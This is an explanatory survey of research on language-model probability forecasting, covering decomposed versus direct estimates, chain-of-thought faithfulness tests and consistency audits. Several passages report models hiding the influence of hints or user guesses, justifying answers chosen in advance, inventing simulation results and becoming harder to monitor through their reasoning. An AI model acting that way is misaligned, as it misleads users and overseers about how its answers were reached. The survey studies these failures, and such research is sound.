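Numerical problems about sources and faults caused almost no incoherence, with mean residuals of 0.055 or less for every model. Verbal descriptions alone also caused little, with six of the seven models between 0.04 and 0.11 on verbal fault problems. The large residuals came from linked claims, where means ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 in the numerical version and from 0.16 to 0.80 in the verbal one. A residual of 0.80 is equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%. Real forecasting questions probably resemble the verbal linked claims most, since they tend to involve several connected events and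 evidence without stated probabilities.

### Which estimate was closer to the truth

The errors in the next table are average distances, in log-odds, from the right probability. A large disagreement is a residual of more than 0.5 in either direction, such as 50% against 63%.

| Model | Direct error | Decomposed error | Decomposed closer, all 130 comparisons | Decomposed closer, large disagreements |
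|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% | 6 of 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% | 10 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% | 16 of 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% | 13 of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% | 9 of 32 |

The decomposed estimate was closer to the right probability than the direct estimate in 39–49% of comparisons, depending on the model. These percentages may count exact ties against decomposition, so the average errors are a safer guide. For most models, the average error differed little between the two methods. Decomposition raised it substantially only for Haiku and lowered it noticeably only for Gemini.

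When the two estimates were far apart, the decomposed one was closer in 16 of 25 cases for Gemini (64%) and 9 of 32 for Haiku (28%). Potash concludes that which estimate to trust depends on the model, but the samples are too small to say so with much confidence. If each estimate were equally likely to be closer, a split at least as uneven as Gemini's would occur about 23% of the time. Haiku's split is harder to attribute to chance, at about 2%, but many of these cases come in pairs from the same problem, and Haiku's result is the most extreme among seven models. Across all the models, the decomposed estimate was closer in 57 of 125 large disagreements (46%). Without a record of a particular model's errors, a user has little reason to favour either estimate.

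When Gemini's direct and decomposed estimates disagreed widely, choosing the better one would still have left a large error. The average error was 1.68 for the direct answer and 1.25 for the decomposed one. If the right answer were 50%, an error of 1.68 would mean answering 84% or 16%, and an error of 1.25 would mean answering 78% or 22%.

In DeepSeek's large disagreements, the decomposed estimates had a larger average error in the probability of the hidden fact (1.06) than in the conditional probabilities (0.63). A model that overlooked the Gazette's record would make this kind of mistake. Across all models, errors on numerical problems were also larger for the hidden fact (0.13) than for the conditionals (0.07). On verbal problems, though, every component had an error of 0.63–0.72, so no single component stood out as the one to fix.

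One battery table shows decomposition working as its advocates hope. It asks what share of 300 batteries would keep most of their capacity if the technicians had charged them all slowly. Slow charging was commoner for batteries from the older production line, which also lasted longer under it. The right calculation weights the survival rates of slowly charged batteries by each line's share of all the batteries:

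0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

DeepSeek and GLM each got every part right but misread the whole question. DeepSeek's direct answer was 0.6735, the survival rate among batteries that happened to receive slow charging, and GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Multiplying the parts would have corrected both answers. These were the only notable errors on the battery tables, so they show one way decomposition can help but not how often it does.

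### Large disagreements as a warning

For every model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with a residual above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of those with a residual of 0.1 or less. A user can calculate the residual without knowing the right probability, so it could help identify answers that need more work.

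Part of the relationship between residuals and errors is arithmetic. If two estimates are 0.5 apart, at least one must be off by 0.25 or more, whatever produced them. The mix of problems may also strengthen the relationship. Numerical problems had small residuals and small errors, while verbal ones had larger residuals and much larger errors, so the residual partly separates easy problems from hard ones. It might be a weaker warning of error for a user whose questions are all hard.

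Agreement between a model's direct and decomposed estimates is weaker evidence that they are accurate than disagreement is that at least one is wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's two estimates were within 0.1 of each other in 94 of 130 comparisons, but its direct answers in those cases still had an average error of 0.25, or about six percentage points near 50%. The decomposed estimates had the same average error, so the errors must have been largely shared, and averaging the two estimates would have removed almost none of the error. Shared errors are easy to explain on verbal problems, since a model that reads "usually" as 70% rather than 80% can do so in every conversation.

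The warning depends on asking the questions in separate conversations. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for Dutch books. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions shared one conversation, the figure fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so the result looks better but the user can no longer learn anything from a disagreement.

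Potash's error figures are likely to differ from those on real forecasts. The right answer to a verbal problem is calculated from numbers the model doesn't see, so a model can lose accuracy just by taking "usually" to mean a different probability from the one the program used. The problems also come already split into cases that cover every possibility, whereas a real forecaster can miss a way the event could happen. Finally, the filter kept only problems with right answers between 10% and 90%, so the results don't cover very small probabilities, where the theoretical case for splitting is strongest.

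### Reasoning and calculation

More reasoning did not make Potash's models more consistent. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest residuals and wrote the least, at 400–500 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek had the third-smallest and wrote about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so comparisons within each model are more informative. When a model reasoned more about one wording of a question than another, the residual was not reliably smaller or larger. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and all were compatible with zero.

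Filbry and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning greatly improved models' estimates. Their main test, ProteinWorld, has eight invented classes of protein. A model receives the starting probability of each class, the statistical rules that link classes to measurements, and the results of up to six experiments. It then states a probability for each class, which the researchers compare with the exact answer from Bayes's rule. Without reasoning, models' final probability for the true class was on average over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's, though part of that gap reflects the agent's better choice of experiments. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact probabilities.

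These findings are compatible because Filbry and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while every model in Potash's test reasoned for at least a few hundred tokens on average. The calculation may not need much text. In ProteinWorld, models typically reached the correct answer and then rechecked it for thousands of unnecessary tokens.

Some calculations are too hard for a model to work through in text. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but had no way to run one, so it reported invented results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal agent. This supports leaving the arithmetic to a program, but only when the problem supplies the inputs.

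In the game of twenty questions, the model supplies the inputs itself. It tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers and judges how well each candidate fits all the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues compared this overall judgement with a probability calculated from the model's judgements about single answers. With reasoning off, the overall judgement soon diverged from the calculated probability. An agent that relied on the calculation ended up assigning the right animal, on average, over 30 percentage points more probability, though it also chose its own questions. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B's overall judgement mostly matched the calculation for up to ten questions.

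The calculated estimate clearly did better than the model's own judgement in this game, but it did worse in Murphy's test on news evidence. The game requires much easier component judgements, such as whether a dolphin swims, while Murphy's test required judging how typical a page of search results would be if a bill were going to pass. Murphy's agent could also reason before answering, which removes much of the advantage of an outside formula.

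A prompt needs very little structure when the problem states its inputs. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used questions about imperfect tests. For example, if a condition affects 10% of cases and a test detects 90% of them, with a 10% false-positive rate, a positive result means a 50% chance of having the condition. Prompting models to write out this short calculation brought their error close to the minimum. Another prompt asked for several candidate probabilities, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Asking for the weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the candidates alone. Several guesses at the whole answer are not a decomposition, because they don't divide the problem into easier parts.

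### Quantities instead of probabilities

Fermi questions also have known answers, and they test whether a model can estimate the parts of a problem well by itself. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021) introduced the first large set of them for language models. It compared direct answers with the results of short programs that the model wrote to combine its estimates. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer loses a third of a point for each factor of ten it is off by. When T5, a small language model of the time, received the relevant facts, its direct answers scored 0.18 and its programs 0.36. When it received only the question and had to supply the parts itself, its direct answers scored 0.21 and its programs 0.03.

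T5 is a very weak model by current standards, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same danger with newer models on the same set of questions. With extended reasoning off, these small open models were normally asked to state an answer first and explain it afterwards. In another version, the models listed factors and a calculator multiplied them. This increased the average error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Adding a list of reference values, such as the world's population, increased the errors further.

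Those errors came from the models' poor choice of factors, since a calculator did the arithmetic. The product of several bad factors can be wrong by any amount, while a direct guess usually stays within a familiar range. But staying within that range also biases the guesses. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, much as people did with the number of car accidents. Splitting the question can in principle correct this bias, as it did for people, but those people used splits that researchers had designed.

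Averaging 30 of a model's answers to the same question reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, because about 91% of the variation in the errors came from mistakes that the model repeated every time. The models also tended to share these mistakes, so a mixture of models did no better than the most accurate model alone.

Two studies of stronger but now dated models found that the way researchers asked had only small effects. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 0.466 on Fermi questions with the plain question and 0.500 with detailed, structured prompts, a gain equivalent to about a tenth of an order of magnitude. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for averages unlikely to appear in training data, such as the typical funding of companies with a particular combination of features. Most models were no more accurate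 than an average of five real cases. Changing the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the format of the estimate made no important difference in tests on GPT-4o and o4-mini.

A model's own statements of uncertainty may be a poor guide to weighting its estimates when a user can't tell which is better. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested such statements on Fermi questions from a school science competition. Ranges that the models said were 99% certain to contain the answer did so about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% certainty and 64% when they asked for 99%, so its stated confidence carried almost no information. Widening the ranges according to past errors brought their accuracy close to the stated level, but this required a set of questions with known answers.

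## Whether the written steps produce the number

A language model may generate probabilities for the steps to fit a final answer it was already likely to give. So when it writes 60% and 70% for the bill's two steps and then answers 42%, the first two figures may not have produced the third, even though a reader will naturally assume they did.

An estimate is *accurate* if it is close to the right probability. It is *auditable* if a reader can trace it to its parts, and if correcting a wrong part changes the answer by the right amount. An estimate can have either property without the other. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the products of factors were easy to check but less accurate than direct guesses. In Murphy's test, the agent was more accurate than the formula, but nobody could recalculate its judgement from its parts.

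Researchers often treat written reasoning as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer moves

Researchers cannot yet directly compare a model's written reasoning with its internal process, so they change part of the question or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

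One way to test this is to ask the model a question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. For the bill, the user might add a guess of 60%. Suppose the model then raises the committee figure from 60% to 80%, multiplies by 70% and answers 56%, without mentioning the guess. The arithmetic is right, but the written steps would mislead a reader about where the 80% came from.

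Another method is to stop the reasoning early and ask for an answer. If the model answers 42% before it has written either factor, the factors did not produce the number.

The most informative test for a calculation is to alter one step and let the model continue. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, the model followed the altered step and calculated 6%. That was not among the answer options, and the model chose 4.67%, which was wrong.

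A user could do the same to the bill by changing the committee figure from 60% to 30% and deleting everything after it. If the steps determine the answer, the model should now give 0.30 × 0.70 = 21%. If it still gives 42%, the written calculation did not affect the answer. An answer of 35% would mean the step only partly determined it. Because the factors multiply, the natural measure is the change in the logarithm of the answer divided by the change in the logarithm of the factor. For the 35% answer, that is ln(35/42)/ln(30/60) = 0.26, so about a quarter of the change, on the log scale, reached the answer.

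A model's answers vary between runs, so the user also has to repeat the unaltered version several times. A model that has been told that this committee approves 60% of its bills would be right to reject an altered figure of 30%, so the best figures to alter are judgements that nothing else in the conversation settles.

Even if halving one of the steps changes the answer to exactly 21%, that would not show that the model got its original 42% from the steps. It could have leaned towards 42% first, chosen 60% and 70% to fit, and still multiplied correctly after the change. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *ignored reasoning*, which has little effect on the answer, from *biased reasoning*, which an unmentioned influence has shaped. Altering a step can detect ignored reasoning, but detecting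 biased reasoning requires a different test, such as adding a hint to the prompt.

### The first results

Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) made the hint test well known. According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the paper found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them with reasoning that never mentioned the bias. In another of its tests, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A. Models became more likely to choose A, and their accuracy on other questions fell by 4.7 percentage points even when they reasoned step by step. According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, such a result rules out the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. That idea was never very plausible, since the model can still see the whole question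 when it answers.

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which appear below. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, averaged over the points at which they did so.

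| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic puzzles | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in easy science, where it could answer without the reasoning. Greater reliance on the steps did not reliably bring greater accuracy. On the logic puzzles, reasoning changed many answers, which made those answers easier to audit, but it raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

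Two further checks were more reassuring. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, so the model wasn't simply using the extra text as time to calculate something it didn't write down. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against information being hidden in the exact wording.

A forecast of the bill probably depends on the written steps less than an algebra answer does, but more than an easy science answer does. The multiplication resembles an algebra problem, but a model can give a reasonable probability without writing anything. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the scores in the trials by Schoenegger and colleagues, though the individual forecasts may still have changed.

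Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. But a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will usually give the same answer with it, so this measure counts its reasoning as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises this problem and retests the size trend on other models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the opposite trend, that larger models follow their steps more. Both findings could be true, since a strong model may be able to answer without written steps but still follow them when they are present.

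### Answering the parts in separate conversations

If the problem is that the model sees the whole question while it writes the steps, one solution is to hide the question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions with a model related to Claude 1.3. In the first, the model reasoned normally. In the second, it wrote and answered sub-questions within one conversation. In the third, which they call factored decomposition, it answered each sub-question in a new conversation and then received the answers together with the original question.

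| | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

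Answering sub-questions in separate conversations made the model rely much more on its steps and roughly halved the harm from a misleading suggestion. It also reduced accuracy by 4.2 points, which means about 30% more wrong answers. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model got 79.7% right, so separate conversations kept only about a third of the accuracy gained from reasoning. Part of the loss probably came from sub-questions that made no sense without their context, which the researchers noticed in the transcripts.

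Answering sub-questions within one conversation made the model about three times as likely to follow an inserted mistake, which suggests that its answer depended more on the written steps. It also made the model more vulnerable to the user's suggestion than ordinary reasoning did. The written steps can therefore determine the answer and still be biased, which is a reason to distrust a calculation such as 60% × 70% = 42% when the model has written all of it in one reply.

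The 33.6% understates how much the model used its sub-answers, because many mistakes in them shouldn't change a multiple-choice answer. One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model's sub-answers were 1996 and 2004, and if 1996 were changed to 1999, the right answer would still be "yes". Probabilities are better suited to this test, since changing either factor of a product should always change the result.

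In all three methods, the model also did the final step by judgement, so it could still disregard the sub-answers. With a formula, the sub-answers determine the estimate, so if the committee figure falls from 60% to 30%, the decomposed estimate falls from 42% to 21%. The trade-off in this experiment was found in one old model, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure whether it would persist after training a model to answer by decomposition. In Potash's tests on current models, decomposed estimates were about as accurate as direct ones for most models, so decomposition may now reduce accuracy less.

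### Models trained to reason

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) gave such models the hint test, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it had affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on the same model and got 74.8%. It suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, an update to the model, and a grader that accepted a broader range of statements as a mention. Such a large gap means that the rate doesn't depend on the model alone. Even at the higher rate, the model didn't mention the hint in about a quarter of the answers it had affected.

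Reasoning models write a long private draft and then a shorter reply, so a user who can read only the reply may miss what influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 freely downloadable models. In 55.4% of them, the draft mentioned the hint but the reply did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it. The reply therefore left out the hint in about two thirds of cases.

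*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the view that leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. It objects that this standard depends on the assumption that a model's internal computation can be written out as a neat sequence of steps. An account can leave out one influence and be right about the others, but for an audit, an omission can be as damaging as a falsehood. If the user's guess moved the committee figure from 60% to 80%, a reader who doesn't know this can't correct for it.

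Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, since India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In other cases, models gave different release dates for the same film depending on which version of the question they were asked.

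The researchers asked 15 models each question ten times and counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. More reasoning didn't always help, just as it didn't make the models in Potash's tests more coherent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with a much larger budget, partly because it invented grounds for answers it had previously declined to give.

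Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may simply lead a model to draw on different facts. But they also found signs of the bias in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began. The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but the test can miss small biases. A bias that moved a forecast of the bill from 30% to 40% would rarely change a yes-or-no answer, so it would hardly affect these rates.

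### Informative without being complete

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that critics hold written reasoning to too strict a standard. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a report of everything that happened inside the model. On this view, the text is useful if it contains enough information for a developer to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might.

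The argument also applies to forecasts, up to a point. If the model writes that the committee has already approved the bill, and it hasn't, that error is worth correcting whether or not the written reasoning is complete. But finding no errors in the reasoning is weaker evidence that the number is sound. The scratchpad argument is also strongest for tasks a model can't do without writing out the steps, and current models can easily multiply 60% by 70% without doing so.

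Models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning and at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's development methods affect these abilities. Models that start out better at predicting text become better at solving problems without written reasoning, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can also make it better at controlling what its reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but they expect stronger models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without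 visible reasoning.

Training might also strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the final answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their output, and report that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer. But reasoning could also predict an answer very well if the answer appeared early and the later steps justified it, so an auditor would still want to change a step and check whether the answer changes.

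### Base rates and adjustments in forecasts

Nearly all these tests used questions with a single right answer, whereas forecasting prompts typically ask for a base rate, some adjustments and a final probability. The Forecast-Dojo prompt described by Ye and colleagues, for instance, tells models to move away from the base rate only as far as the evidence justifies. There seems to be no published test that alters the base rate in such a forecast and checks whether the final probability changes accordingly. The faithfulness of probability forecasts therefore has to be inferred largely from other tasks.

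The closest studies change the information a model receives rather than its reasoning. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) measures how far a model's probabilities move after one new sentence, presented either as something learned or as something someone said. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares models' revisions with those of human forecasters. The models often revised their forecasts in a different direction from the humans, and their probabilities were poorly calibrated even when they reasoned in the right direction. Some of the models tested had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

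The second finding shows a weakness of reasoning in words. Suppose a model gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, then raises its forecast because the committee chair now supports the bill. That explanation is as compatible with a new forecast of 33% as with one of 60%. A reader can check the direction of the change, but can check its size only if the model writes the adjustment as a number.

The missing test would be easy to run with numbers. Suppose a model's reasoning starts with a base rate of 20%, doubles the odds because of the chair's support, and arrives at 33%. A researcher changes the base rate to 10% and has the model continue from there. Doubling odds of 1 to 9 gives 2 to 9, so the answer should be 18%. On the log-odds scale, the base rate and the answer should both fall by 0.81. If the model outputs 30%, its answer has fallen by only 0.15, about a fifth of the drop in the base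 rate.

The hint test can also be adapted to forecasting, because many forecasting prompts include a market price. A researcher could raise the price from 30% to 50% and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model may have good reason to move its forecast towards the new price. But if it also raises its base rate and adjustments to match, and never mentions the price, its written steps hide the fact that it copied the market. The forecast could still score well, because market prices are often accurate.

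A formula avoids some of these problems because a reader can check the final step. The system described by Cao and colleagues multiplies a base probability's odds by a stated factor for each consideration, so a change in the base rate always has its full effect on the final estimate. The inputs can't be checked in the same way. The 60% for the committee is a model's estimate, and the reasoning given for it may not explain it. But it is a smaller claim than the final forecast, and a reader can compare it with, for example, the committee's record on similar bills.

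## Consistency audits of forecasters without known outcomes

A user can check whether a model's probability estimates are consistent without knowing the outcomes, by asking it several related questions in separate conversations and seeing whether the answers obey the laws of probability. This is useful because a Brier score can't be calculated without an outcome, and a model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how it reached an estimate. In a *consistency audit*, researchers run this check on hundreds or thousands of sets of questions and count how often the answers conflict.

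### Forecasters that nobody can grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose such audits for systems that are better than people at their task. Researchers can measure a chess program's overall strength by letting it play, but if it gives White a 70% chance in a particular position, no person knows enough to correct it. Conflicts between answers are much easier to spot. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, somebody who knows nothing about football can see that at least one figure must be wrong.

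Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, so researchers often test models on past questions instead. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the answers may have been in a model's training data, and that past questions may not cover a new subject, such as pandemics before 2020. Some forecasts can never be scored. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have offended on release.

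### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of the expected result. The score should stay the same if the two players swap sides and nothing else changes. In 400,000 positions from real games, the scores before and after the swap differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%.

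Other checks found more failures. Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score of a position without pawns or castling. But in 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, it changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move Leela had recommended.

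Failures this rare are easy to miss, so the researchers also ran a search that repeatedly altered positions to make the scores disagree more. The search found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Letting Leela examine eight times as many continuations before scoring a position reduced the failures only three- to sevenfold. A low failure rate on randomly chosen questions may therefore be weak evidence about the worst errors.

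The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. They scored the size of each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. For an event and its opposite, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
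| Rewordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move in the only possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes's rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check used quantities such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower. Randomness explains only a small part of these results, because asking exactly the same question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as asking reworded versions.

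GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on every check except Bayes's rule. Fluri and colleagues infer that complicated checks may continue to expose failures as models improve. But the Bayes's rule check, in the last row, uses a stricter standard. It takes the square root of the difference between P(A | B) × P(B) and P(B | A) × P(A), which should be equal. A gap of 4 percentage points therefore counts as a strong violation, because √0.04 = 0.2, whereas the first two checks require a gap of 20 points.

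The researchers also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both. Strong violations of the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but they rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewordings and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes's rule. Each increase amounts to about five questions, so both may be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that greater consistency on one check made the model more consistent on the others.

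Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

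All these language models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The legal results, like those from chess, show that an auditor who knows where to look finds far more inconsistencies.

### Ten checks in a common unit

Paleka and colleagues built a larger audit with ten checks. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All had known outcomes, so they could also test whether consistent forecasters were more accurate. A model combined the questions into logically linked sets, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The forecasters were eight models from 2024 or earlier, most tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. None could search for news.

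Two of the checks compare a direct estimate with a decomposed one. The conditional check multiplies the model's probability for one event by its probability for a second event given the first, then compares the product with the model's direct estimate that both will happen. The expected-evidence check takes the model's estimates of an event's probability under two scenarios, weights them by the probability of each scenario, and compares the sum with the model's direct estimate for the event.

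| Check | Rule | Correlation with Brier score: site questions | Correlation with Brier score: news questions | o1-mini's failures: site / news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
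| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Double conditional | The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
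| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% |

Paleka and colleagues measure every kind of failure as the profit of an imaginary trader, so that different kinds can be compared. The model's probabilities are the opening prices in a market where trades move the prices. A trader who moves the price of a question from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the answer turns out to be yes, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it turns out to be no. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. This profit is limited because the price moves, unlike in the fixed-price bets against the bill forecast.

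For the negation check, the guaranteed profit has an exact formula. If the model gives a probability of a to an event and b to its opposite, it is

−2 × ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, for a total of 1.1. The two square roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so the profit is −2 × ln 0.995, or about 0.01. The trader earns this whether or not the event happens, by moving the first price down to 0.45 and the second to 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first trade and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

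Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which a total of 110% just reaches when the forecasts are near the middle of the scale. Like log-odds, the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of 0.057, more than five times the threshold.

By this standard, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed the conditional check on 41% of the site questions and 66% of the news questions. It also failed the paraphrase check, which involves no decomposition, more than half the time. Much of the disagreement between its direct and decomposed estimates may therefore have come from answers that changed with the wording, as in Potash's tests.

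The audit also covers questions that had no answers yet. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028 and combined them into 3,000 sets. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the consequence checks.

### Do consistent models forecast better?

A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores. On the site questions, the conditional check has the highest correlation, at 0.92, while negation, the most obvious check, has a correlation of 0.60. On the news questions, the correlation for negation is −0.36, so forecasters that were more consistent by this check were, if anything, less accurate.

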